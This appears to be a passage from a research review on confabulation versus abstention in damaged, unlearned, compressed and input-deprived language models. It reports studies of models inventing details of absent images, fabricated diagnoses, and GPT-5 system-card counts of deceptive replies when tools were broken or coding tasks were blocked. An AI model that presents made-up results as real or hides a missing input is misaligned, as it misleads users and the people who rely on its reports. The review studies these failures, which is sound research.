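In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about a billion weights each. Each lesion set 25% to 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. The models then responded to 20 prompts to describe a scene, pick a word from a list, answer a simple question or repeat a phrase. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 replies for 21 symptoms. It also scored 6,000 speech samples from AphasiaBank, a clinical collection, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers.

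| Symptom | Human samples | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words (anomia) | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The second row matters most here. A person who can't find a word often pauses, starts again or talks around it, so listeners notice the difficulty even if the speaker doesn't mention it. The damaged models almost never showed this symptom. A likely reason is that a model always produces a next token and learned mostly from edited text, from which writers usually remove their hesitations. If so, damaged models lack both the explicit admission and the involuntary signs that human listeners rely on.

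The printed replies vary widely. Several respond to a prompt to describe a scene in which a boy is pushing a girl. One damaged model kept repeating that the boy is pushing the girl. Another wrote, "She has a thing. The boy has a thing." A model asked to name a cutting tool answered "kneec" and added that this was not a common object. Most of these failures would be obvious to a reader.

The figures in the table also come from very small models. Models trained to follow instructions showed 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions, and damaging a single layer of a model with 7 billion weights produced no detectable symptoms. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a large assistant would fail visibly.

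### Naming pictures

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA 1.6, an open model that accepts images, a standard clinical test with 175 scored pictures. They prompted it to answer with a single word. They damaged one layer at a time by multiplying some of its weights by random noise, in 4,000 combinations of layer, amount of noise and share of the layer affected. A classifier sorted the replies into the seven categories clinicians use, and the researchers compared the results with those of 278 people with aphasia.

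The errors included "corn" for peas, "Pencil" for a pen, and both "Ideas" and the non-word "sassd" for a tractor. Damage to the early layers mostly led to no response. Damage to later layers produced more related words and, with heavy noise, more non-words.

Over nearly 37 million replies from all settings, the totals were:

| Reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 39.9% |
| Wrong but real word | 11.9% |
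| Non-word | 21.1% |
| No response | 27.2% |

Under this kind of damage, obvious failures were about four times as common as real but wrong words. However, even at the lowest noise level, the typical random change to a weight was larger than the weight itself. Milder damage could produce a very different mix of errors, and only a real but wrong word, such as "corn", would be likely to mislead a user.

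On average, the patients gave no response to 38.4 of the 175 pictures (21.9%). Non-responses made up about 42% of all failures for patients and 45% for the model. These shares are similar, but the model's depends on how much noise the researchers chose to include. For 97.8% of patients, the researchers report that some setting reproduced at least six of the seven category counts, but this takes the best result from 4,000 settings and 50 random seeds. When they took the median over seeds for each patient's best setting, the figure was 55.8%.

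### The model that said it knew Cinderella

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to asking a damaged model about its own ability. Its researchers switched off attention heads in 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3.5 9B, and asked them to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They searched for lesions that made the reply resemble aphasia:

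1. They switched off each head alone and ranked the heads by how aphasic a classifier found the resulting reply.
2. They switched off heads together, in that order, until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%.
3. They restored every head that the effect did not need.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target type. It switched off 101 of the 1,600 attention heads in Llama 2 13B. When asked whether it knew the story of Cinderella, the damaged model replied, "Yes, I am familiar with the story of Cinder" before reaching the length limit. When asked to tell the story, it wrote only "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

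The two questions were separate prompts, so when the model answered yes, its prompt contained no failed attempt at the story. The evidence is therefore too weak to compare the model with a patient who insists that a paralysed arm works. The model's answer may even have been true, because its weights may still have contained the plot, just as a person with Broca's aphasia can know a story and be unable to tell it. The example shows that a damaged model can still claim knowledge it can't use, but not whether the model would have detected the failure if someone had pointed to its garbled story and asked what went wrong.

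The damage seems to have acted mainly while the model was reading the request. When the researchers switched the heads off only while the model was writing its reply, the aphasia-like reply disappeared in 53 of the 54 cases. This may be one reason for off-task replies, since a model that has misread the request may be answering a different one. In an earlier search by the same group, Llama 2 7B with three heads switched off responded to the Cinderella prompt with a request for information about "your company".

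### Whether an admission would have counted

None of these five studies reports how often a damaged model stated that it could not do the task. Their scoring would often have hidden such a statement:

| Study | Where a statement of inability would go |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Failed retrieval, like any other wrong answer |
| Gema and colleagues | Wrong answer on the reading tests |
| Roll and colleagues | No category of its own |
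| Yang and colleagues | "No response", together with blank replies and descriptions |
| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | Often removed by the search itself |

In the data from Roll and colleagues, one damaged model began to describe the scene with the boy and the girl, then apologised for being unable to fulfil the request. The scorer marked the reply as off-topic. The apology looks more like a stock refusal than a report of damage, but a real report might have received the same label.

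The picture-naming study has ten million "no response" replies, and some may well be admissions of inability. Yang and colleagues define the category to include such statements, but elsewhere they describe it as empty output, and they give no examples. A user who gets a blank reply can at least see that something is wrong, though not what, and a model can produce one without having detected anything.

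The Cinderella study filtered out admissions of inability in two ways. If an intact model said it knew the story, the researchers rejected any lesion that made it answer no. They also trained their classifier to recognise machine failures using examples that another model had flagged, following instructions that listed apologies alongside stray brackets and endless loops. The search therefore tended to avoid lesions that made a model apologise. These choices make sense in a study of aphasia, but because of them we can't use the Llama example to estimate how often damaged models claim to know the story.

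The appendices report at least three lesions that made a model deny knowing Cinderella. A damaged GPT-2 XL wrote, "I don't know anything about her, but she's a pretty girl", and added that she had to go to the ball. With several of the search methods, Pythia models replied, "I don't know, but it's a good one!", which the classifier labeled as aphasia. A damaged model can therefore still produce "I don't know", but these replies don't show that it detected the damage, because the phrase is common in ordinary text and the searches selected for short replies.

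### How the type of ablation can change the outcome

The replacement that researchers choose for the missing part can by itself turn an abstention into a confabulation. In the contract example, with slightly different invented numbers, suppose that one head adds 5 to the logit of the city it finds in the document. On every prompt, it also adds 2 to the logit of "I", the first word of "I can't find it".

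| What replaces the head's output | Lisbon (correct) | London | "I can't find it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 88% | 4% | 7% |
| Zeros | 10% | 74% | 16% |
| Its average over many contracts | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| Its output on a contract that names London | <1% | 99% | 1% |

Zero ablation removes both the information about the city and the constant push towards abstaining, so the model makes up an answer. Mean ablation removes the information about the city but keeps that push, so the model abstains. Resample ablation replaces the information with that of the wrong city.

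*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* notes that switching off an attention head in GPT-2 XL or Pythia also removes a fixed term that the head adds at every position. Nobody has shown that this term affects whether a model says it cannot answer, but a study that switches heads off only by setting their output to zero can't rule it out.

Roll and colleagues found similar symptoms when they replaced weights with their average instead of zero. This gives some support to their main comparison, but it is a different test from mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average. In the picture-naming study, the form of the damage did matter. In an early comparison with 81 patients, noise reproduced all seven error counts for 36.5% of them, while two ways of setting weights to zero did so for 26.5% and 6.7%.

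Lesions can push a model outside its normal range of activity, so Roll and colleagues treat theirs as stress tests, not as evidence of what each part normally does. The results can be unpredictable. With the Cinderella lesions, restoring just one of the disabled heads often ended the aphasia-like reply but often made the text worse. About 80% of the new replies were machine gibberish, and only 13% resembled healthy speech.

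The settings for choosing tokens also affect what a fault looks like. Roll and colleagues mostly took the most likely token at each step and did not discourage repetition, a setup that makes loops more likely. When they added some randomness and a penalty for repeated words, the loops from one type of lesion in Gemma 3 1B disappeared. Software that suppresses repetition may therefore remove one of the few signs of damage that a user could see.

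### When the rest of the model compensates

The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues called the "Hydra effect" can also keep damage to a model from showing in its output. In the retrieval experiments, weaker heads still recovered pieces of the hidden sentence after the strongest heads were disabled, so some answers stayed partly right, which probably made them more believable.

However, the text can stay the same even if the model hasn't compensated for the disabled part. In Llama 2 13B, switching off any one of 1,305 of the 1,600 heads left every word of the Cinderella story unchanged. Some of these heads may have nothing to do with the task. Switching off others may have lowered the probability of the chosen words, but not enough for another word to overtake them, and a test that always picks the most likely token can't detect that.

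In the first version of the contract example, losing the head cut Lisbon's logit from 6 to 1, which made London the most likely answer. If later components add back 3, Lisbon's logit rises to 4 and Lisbon is again the most likely answer, at 71% instead of the original 95%. The user sees the same correct reply as before the head was lost. But Lisbon's margin over London has shrunk from 3 to 1, so a second, smaller fault could change the answer to London with no earlier sign of trouble.

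If an experiment removes only one part of a model at a time, backup parts can compensate and hide confabulation, and a researcher might conclude that the ability is safe. To see what the model does without the ability, researchers have to remove the backups too. But removing more parts increases the risk of damaging those the model needs in order to say that it cannot answer.

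## Abilities removed by retraining or compression

Unlike ablation, retraining and compression change a model's weights, so the loss of ability lasts. It also happens in models that people use. Developers retrain models to remove private or dangerous information, and compress them to run on cheaper hardware. In both cases they try to preserve the models' other abilities, which makes these models more realistic examples of a disabled ability than a model with a hundred attention heads switched off.

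### How a model unlearns a fact

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. One motive is European privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data erased. Most methods minimise a sum of two losses:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss penalises changes to what the model should keep, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

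An early example is *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained a model to replace details of the Potter books with generic alternatives. The TOFU benchmark (2024) has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model about the authors, then make it unlearn some of them. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere.

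One of these authors, Evelyn Desmet, was born in Brussels. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows what several unlearned models replied when asked where she was born. The two rows marked "invented" illustrate methods that the paper's examples don't cover.

| Training objective | Reply |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels, Belgium. |
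| Raise the loss on the old answer | Des nobody, a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth, and evelyn |
| Raise the loss, with a brake | everybody. |
| Favour substitutes | Evelyn Desmet was born in London, England. |
| Scramble internal states (invented) | Evelyn Desmet was born in Lyon, where her father sold books. |
| Train an "I don't know" reply (invented) | I don't know where Evelyn Desmet was born. |
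| Reduce attention to fact-bearing words | Nobody knows. |

Raising the loss on the old answer, or gradient ascent, is ordinary training in reverse. If training could adjust the logits directly, a small step of size η would have these effects:

- The logit of "Brussels" falls by η × (1 − its probability).
- The logit of every other token rises by η × that token's probability.

If "London" has a probability of 6% and "Sorry" 0.1%, the logit of "London" gains 60 times as much as that of "Sorry". Gradient ascent therefore widens the gap between the runner-up and the apology, which damage left unchanged in the earlier basketball example. Real training changes weights that many words share, and this loss has no upper limit, so the result is often broken text instead of a coherent wrong answer.

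Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. Its push against the old answer, relative to gradient ascent, is

relative strength = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original one, and β is a setting. With β = 1, the push has full strength at the start and about 2% of it once the answer is a hundred times less likely. This protects the rest of the model better but still does nothing to favour an admission of ignorance.

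The method that led the model to place Desmet in London subtracts the logits of a small assistant model, which has learned the unwanted facts, from those of the main model. With another method that favours substitute answers, the model answered that Desmet "is a Belgian author", which still reveals part of the fact.

The best-known scrambling method, RMU, trains a model until one layer's activity on the unwanted topic resembles a fixed random pattern. Later layers then receive little usable information, but the training loss doesn't specify what they should produce. Only "I don't know" training specifies the reply, by pairing the unwanted questions with refusals.

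The reply "Nobody knows" is also false, though it looks like the best of those that Tan and colleagues report. It presents a gap in the model as a gap in human knowledge, so a user would have no reason to look elsewhere.

### How often unlearned models abstain

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested nine unlearning methods on hazardous biology. They gave each model about 1,200 open-ended questions and counted explicit refusals and statements of uncertainty. When a model declined to answer, they asked it whether it was really sure it didn't know.

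| Model | Declined at first | Still declined after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Scrambled (RMU) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Scrambled, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| Scrambled, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

Scrambling removed much of the knowledge without making the model more likely to decline. Refusal rates stayed low for scrambling and gradient ascent even when models were prompted to refuse if unsure. Gu and colleagues propose ReVa, which continues training with RMU's objective but replaces the random pattern with the average internal state from 20 questions that the scrambled model had declined. This suggests that the model could already produce a refusal, but that losing the knowledge didn't trigger one.

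The follow-up figures are less reliable than the first-round ones. The follow-up question required a yes or no answer, and "no" counted as abandoning the refusal, but it could also have meant "No, I don't know."

A high abstention score can be misleading. In a multiple-choice version, models trained by gradient ascent often chose option E, "I don't know", but they chose option E about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, an NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the sentence about the weather 18%, both close to the 20% expected by chance. These models also put nearly all their probability on very few first tokens, so this kind of damage made them look more certain.

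Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) found a similar result in *GONE* with ordinary facts from a public database. Their method, NEDS, combines NPO with training that protects related facts. In their main test on Llama 3 8B, it removed the answer to every direct question, and the model never refused. Gradient ascent and plain NPO also produced no refusals. Dahal and colleagues define the desired outcome as a refusal becoming more likely than the old answer, but the model will refuse only if a refusal is also more likely than every other possible reply.

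Models that have unlearned a topic often reply with gibberish rather than believable falsehoods. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a 3-billion-weight Llama model unlearn four topics in turn, including the *Challenger* disaster and the Salem witch trials. Gradient ascent with a retain loss produced gibberish on 84% of questions about these topics, and NPO on 25%. A language model scored the replies and disagreed with human raters on only 4 of 278. A method that produces less gibberish isn't necessarily safer, because a readable reply can still be made up.

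In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the amount of invention depended on how thoroughly the training blocked the fact. Their method reduces attention to the words that carry it:

| Reduction in attention | Replies with a coherent false statement |
|---|---|
| 20% | 62% |
| 40% | 59% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 99% | 0% |

This is consistent with the earlier prediction that wider damage can be less misleading than narrow damage. But a score of 0% doesn't mean the model always abstained, because garbled text also counts as free of false statements. For example, one reply about another author became garbled after "Jaime was born on".

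### When invention counts as success

Unlearning usually aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked for the effective date of an invented contract between two invented companies. The original model correctly gave a date in 1998, while models that had undergone gradient ascent and NPO gave dates in 2007 and 2019. A model retrained without the contract also made up a date, in 2002, even though no unlearning method had damaged it.

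An unlearned model that imitates this ideal will therefore make things up as well, and a common score rewards it for doing so. "Forget quality" measures how closely an unlearned model resembles a retrained one. In Tan and colleagues' main comparison, the method that placed Desmet in London scored highest, at 0.89, while the one that produced the answer "Nobody knows" scored 0.17. Accuracy scores have a similar problem, since they favour a guess over "I don't know".

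LUNAR instead trains the model to treat questions about forgotten material like questions about things that don't exist. It calculates the difference between the average internal states for the two kinds of question. It then makes this steering permanent by changing the weights of one MLP block so that questions about forgotten material produce the shifted state. When asked about the contract, the model replied that it could not determine the date, and it named both companies. Shen and colleagues also report that the effect persisted after quantization, a form of compression.

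### Training a refusal without hiding the fact

A model trained to refuse can still have the knowledge it withholds. Gu and colleagues found that "I don't know" training on its own produced many refusals, but the model could still pick the right answers in multiple-choice tests. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports a forgetting score of 61 for such training on the largest TOFU task, and more than 80 when it was combined with a method that suppresses the facts.

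Several recent methods therefore train removal and refusal together. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) does this for models that accept images, using one loss to remove the answer and another to teach the refusal. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) instead handles refusal with a rule outside the model. Software calculates a score from the model's output and replaces the reply with a prepared refusal if the score crosses a threshold.

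Peleg and colleagues' method, JensUn++, trains the model to say it is unable to verify the information, as it already does when asked about non-existent facts. Some training examples begin with part of the old answer and then switch to the refusal, so the model learns to stop even after it has started to give the old answer. Adding these examples reduced the share of *Challenger* facts that at least one phrasing of the question could still bring out from 48% to 0%. After being trained to refuse on all four topics, the Llama model still revealed 3% of the facts and produced no gibberish.

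### Refusals and errors on nearby topics

A model that learns to decline questions about the *Challenger* disaster may also decline questions about the shuttle's earlier flights. On such closely related questions, JensUn++ lowered accuracy from 44% to 39% in the Llama model and from 39% to 29% in a Ministral model. Gradient ascent with a retain loss lowered it much further, to 17% and 12%. Wrongful refusals and wrong answers both reduce accuracy, so these figures give only an upper limit on wrongful refusals.

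Unlearning can also damage answers to unrelated questions that share a word with the forgotten material. When the training data included the name "Challenger" only in questions to be forgotten, most methods also made the model fail when asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in "Challenger". The correct answer is L, but an NPO model output C. JensUn++ still gave the correct letter.

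*Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026) describes the same problem in models that accept images, where the part trained to refuse responds too strongly to inputs that partly resemble a forgotten concept. The paper's method weakens that part's influence when the input is less relevant to what the model was meant to forget. *ICCU* (2026) uses a filter with explicit rules to decide which questions to refuse. It refused more than 93% of questions on the target topics and fewer than 4% of general-knowledge questions. Because such a filter works by recognising the topic, it can be precise, but its refusals don't show whether the model still knows the answer.

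Unlearning can also damage abilities with no obvious link to the target. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) searched for such failures. One model, when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, repeated the word "here". Its unlearning had not targeted mushrooms, so no trained refusal covered the question.

### Models that never learned a subject

Developers can also filter a subject out of the training text from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this with material related to biological threats. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. For some models they removed whole medical documents from the training text, and for others they removed only the medical words and phrases within documents.

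After training as chatbots, the largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but did normally on unrelated subjects. They generally tried to answer everyday health questions, and their replies ranged from obvious breakdown to fluent, made-up answers. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating "bacteria". Another named cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips.

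The models' internal states did contain a sign that the subject was unfamiliar. A simple classifier reading those states could tell medical from non-medical words nearly as well as with an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose original training data had medical words and phrases replaced by a placeholder refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model whose data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

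So not knowing a subject can make it easier to teach a model to abstain, but it didn't make the models abstain by itself. Filtered models were also worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, which fits Rathi and Radford's suggestion that filtered models mainly distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

### Pruning and quantization

Pruning deletes weights that seem to matter little. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Neither is meant to remove a particular ability, so any loss is a side effect that the developer may not notice.

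*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows how a standard test can miss the loss of an ability. The study used questions that a model answered correctly both in its own words and from a list of options, then repeated both tests after pruning the model. After heavy pruning, models often could no longer produce the answer but still picked it from the list. The right answer had dropped in the model's ranking of possible answers without disappearing, as "Lisbon" did in the contract example. A developer who checked only multiple-choice scores would conclude that the model had kept the knowledge, even though users were getting wrong answers.

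It is less clear whether accuracy falls faster than confidence. According to *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a 2024 study by Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization lowered confidence in the right answers and worsened calibration, most of all on questions where the original model was unsure. Later work found that the size of the change varies between model families, and that developers can correct much of it after quantization.

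*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that quantization barely changed average confidence, although 4-bit models were usually slightly less confident and some combinations of model and task showed larger drops. Higher confidence did not consistently go with higher accuracy. These results don't support a general rule that compressed models become overconfident, but an average can hide a few questions that a model can no longer answer correctly but remains confident about.

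*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) examined abstention more directly. It tested software that withholds a model's answer when an uncertainty score is too high, comparing three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on science questions. The risk of error stayed within the chosen limit at every precision when the researchers set the cutoff using the compressed model itself. The share of questions answered changed more. At 4 bits, the uncertainty scores for Google's Gemma rose, so the software withheld more of its answers. A cutoff set using the original model might not keep the compressed model's risk of error within the limit.

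The way engineers compress a model also affects how well it recognises unanswerable questions. Quantization tools often use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing this sample across eight models and nine benchmarks. Samples weighted heavily towards questions the original model was unsure about best preserved its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Less heavily weighted samples worked better for ordinary multiple-choice questions. A compressed model can therefore keep its accuracy but lose some of its ability to recognise when a question is unanswerable.

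Pruning may disturb refusals more than quantization does. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that pruning often changed where in the model the activation direction behind refusals arises, while quantization did not. It studied refusals of harmful requests, which may depend on different components than saying "I don't know" does. There seem to be no direct counts of how often compressed chatbots say "I don't know" in their own words.

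### Lost fact or lost signal

Retraining and compression can change many weights at once, so it is rarely possible to tell from the reply alone whether the model lost the fact, the signal that it knows the fact, or both. If a model says it doesn't know where Desmet was born, it may have lost the birthplace, it may no longer recognize her name, or training may have taught it to refuse even though it still stores the fact.

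An invented answer is just as ambiguous. The model that moved Desmet to London may still have treated her name as familiar. But the retrained model in Shen and colleagues' example had never seen the contract, and it still invented a date. Under the earlier scheme, a model lacking both the fact and the known-answer signal should have abstained. A likely reason it didn't is that its training included many similar questions about other contracts, presumably all with answers, which could have taught it to give a date whenever a question asked for one.

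Researchers could narrow down the cause with two measurements, each taken before and after retraining or compression. A multiple-choice test would show whether the model can still recognise the answer, and measuring its known-answer features would show whether it still treats the name as familiar. If those features stayed active after the model had lost the fact, that would be good evidence that they help cause the confabulation.

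## Tests with missing images, files and tools

When a user asks about a photograph that failed to upload, the model is undamaged and the photograph is visibly missing from the prompt. Tests of such cases show how deployed systems behave without an image, file or tool they rely on.

### Questions about images that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images, such as which type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, without attaching any images. The question set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including brain scans, licence plates and floor plans. The researchers sent the questions through the companies' programming interfaces, which let other software use a model, and gave no further instructions. If a question also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a request to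 answer based on the image.

In this test, a reply counts as a "mirage" if it describes the absent image without expressing doubt or mentioning that it is missing. The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such replies more than 60% of the time on average. Some newer versions did so more often than their predecessors. All of these models are now about a year old or older.

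The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro reported that a Texas licence plate read BYR 3342 and that a crowd contained exactly 98 people. When asked about a tissue slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the textbook features of the tissue it named. Gemini 3 Pro answered that a newspaper was in Spanish, but on a lower reasoning setting it answered Chinese. Like the Golden Gate Bridge reply from the model with masked retrieval heads, these answers are plausible for the question but are not based on any evidence.

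GPT-5 also judged the replies. It received each reply without the question and checked whether the reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every other reply counted as a mirage, including any that were vague or off-topic. The judge also treated "I can't see an image" and "this might be a fracture" alike, though a user could learn what went wrong only from the first. The share of replies that admitted the image was missing may therefore be smaller than the share not counted as mirages.

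### How the prompt changes the rate

In a second run, Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a kind of instruction common in evaluations. Although there was no such evidence, most models now produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Models normally noticed a missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces, which suggests that the apps contain some safeguard. With the added line, models did about as badly in the apps as through the interfaces.

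The test is fair even though the line was false, because a real fault could produce the same prompt. If a file gets lost after the software has recorded it, the model receives a note about an attachment but no attachment. The user most needs a safeguard when this happens.

### Two hundred requests for a diagnosis

To see what models invent, Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, then asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this for five kinds of image: a skin mole, a heart tracing (ECG), a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times, changing only the random seed.

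Among the most common results were "normal" and a category that combined refusals to diagnose, empty replies and replies that pointed out the missing image. Diagnoses of disease, taken together, were more common than either. They often included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

The bias may come from the images that usually accompany such questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) points out that images tend to enter training collections because someone found them noteworthy. People also seldom ask for a diagnosis of a mole that doesn't worry them. If the model answers as though it had received a typical image for the question, it will probably report disease.

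The test covered only one model, which was prompted to give a diagnosis in a fixed format. Other models can err in the opposite direction. When asked in Phantom-0 whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, GPT-5 reported no acute problem, in the usual radiology format. A false all-clear could be more dangerous than a false alarm because it gives the patient less reason to seek a second opinion.

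### Answering as if the image were there

Models can also get many test questions right without the image. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the visual input. Without it, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and answer options must therefore contain many clues to the correct answers.

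The 70% to 80% figure exaggerates this effect because it doesn't subtract what a model would get right by chance. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing scores 50%. If a model scored 70% with the images, random guessing would achieve 71% of that accuracy. The paper also states that the models' accuracy without images was always higher than the amount the images added, but counts elsewhere in the paper don't fit this claim. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 32% right without images and 69% with them, so the images added 37 percentage points.

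GPT-5.1 answered questions from three benchmarks twice, both times without images. The first prompt was the usual one, which assumes that an image is present. The second added that the image had been removed, and told the model to take its best guess and write down its reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better with the first prompt in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

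Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model has at least two ways of working. When told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the text of the question. When it proceeds as if the image were there, it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. Both prompts went to the same model with the same questions, so the difference must come from the added words. But those words revealed that the image was missing and also requested a guess and a reason. A prompt that only revealed the missing image would show whether that information alone changes how the model answers.

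Whatever the mechanism, the result adds to the earlier argument about scoring. GPT-5.1 earned more points on these benchmarks when it behaved as if it had an image than when it treated the image as missing and guessed. A request for the image would have earned no points.

### Why ordinary training doesn't prevent it

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train models on images. Their first argument is that training may barely penalise a model for ignoring the image. They prove that

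loss of the best model that ignores the image − loss of the best model that uses it = information the image adds once the question is known

Suppose a hypothetical training set contains many questions about whether a scan shows a fracture, and the scan always shows the answer. If half the answers are yes, using the scans gives a model one bit of information per question. If 90% of the answers are yes, it gives the model only 0.47 bits. The scans add less information when the answers are more predictable.

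In the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues used, seeing the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the subject. Where the gain is large, training strongly favors using the image.

Ahmed and colleagues' second argument applies more widely. If every training question comes with the right image, the model gets no examples of what to do when the image is missing. Their derivation assumes that the model then answers as if it had been given the image most likely to accompany the question. This assumption fits the bias in the diagnoses.

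Ordinary training doesn't include examples of missing images, just as it doesn't include examples of damaged components. But developers can add examples of missing images far more easily than examples of missing abilities.

Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models to refuse questions that came with an invalid image. They first trained the models to match questions with images. In the second stage, each question appeared with four inputs: the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image from another subject. The models were trained to answer when given the right image and refuse when given the other three. Before this training, the models produced mirages on 45% to 88% of new questions with an invalid image, compared with 3% to 18% afterwards.

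Mirages about black images disappeared. Most of those that remained involved a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. People also find these cases hard to judge, and two human reviewers disagreed on 46 of the 140 they checked. The training also made the model wrongly decline to answer questions about valid images, between 3.5% and 25% of the time across four training runs of a single model.

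The improvement came from training on examples with wrong or blank images, not from general training in refusing. This suggests that a model learns to report a particular kind of missing input by training on examples of that kind. If so, training a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about obscure facts may not teach it to report a missing image.

### Other follow-up tests

High mirage rates aren't limited to the Phantom-0 questions. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) report rates of 57% to 75% across 14 models, using about 19,000 samples in ten subject areas. The inputs included unrelated and blank images. They mainly propose a separate program that checks whether the image fits the question before the user sees an answer. Three of these researchers also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

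A blank image differs slightly from a missing one because the model still receives something to describe. Ahmed and colleagues allowed for this by giving their judge a caption of the image the model had received. A reply that correctly described the wrong image did not count as a mirage.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for mirages in the internal activity of models. It compares a model's replies to each question with and without the image to label those that seem not to depend on the image. It then tests whether a classifier can recover the label from the model's internal activity. On a set of radiology questions, it finds evidence of two mechanisms. In one, cues in the text lead to the answer, and in the other, the model seems to represent a "spurious image" that it never received.

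The second mechanism would support the idea that a model can proceed as if it had seen something. But the labels are indirect. A model might use an image when it has one and still give the same answer without it, because the answer is easy to guess.

### OpenAI's training with disabled tools

OpenAI has trained its models on missing inputs since at least 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document describing the model's safety tests, reports that earlier models invented information when a tool was unreliable or an input was missing. The company therefore gave GPT-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering, tasks it could not complete, and rewarded it for honestly admitting this. There were three kinds:

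- Coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as no network access.
- Questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes.
- Requests from which OpenAI had removed something important, such as the image a question was about.

OpenAI then compared GPT-5-thinking with o3, its previous leading reasoning model. The table shows the share of replies that it classified as deceptive.

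| Test | o3 | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Questions that need a browser, with the browser broken | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

These large improvements show that a model can learn to report a missing input or tool. The rewards may not be the only cause, because the two models also differ in other ways. In OpenAI's breakdown of the coding results by obstacle, GPT-5-thinking did better on ten of the eleven types.

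The tests also closely match the training. A fourth test, AbstentionBench, is less similar because it mostly covers flawed or unanswerable questions. GPT-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. This gain of nine percentage points is much smaller than the gains of 30 to 78 points on the other tests. A model that has learned to report a broken browser may therefore have learned much less about admitting ignorance in general.

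### Missing inputs in later OpenAI models

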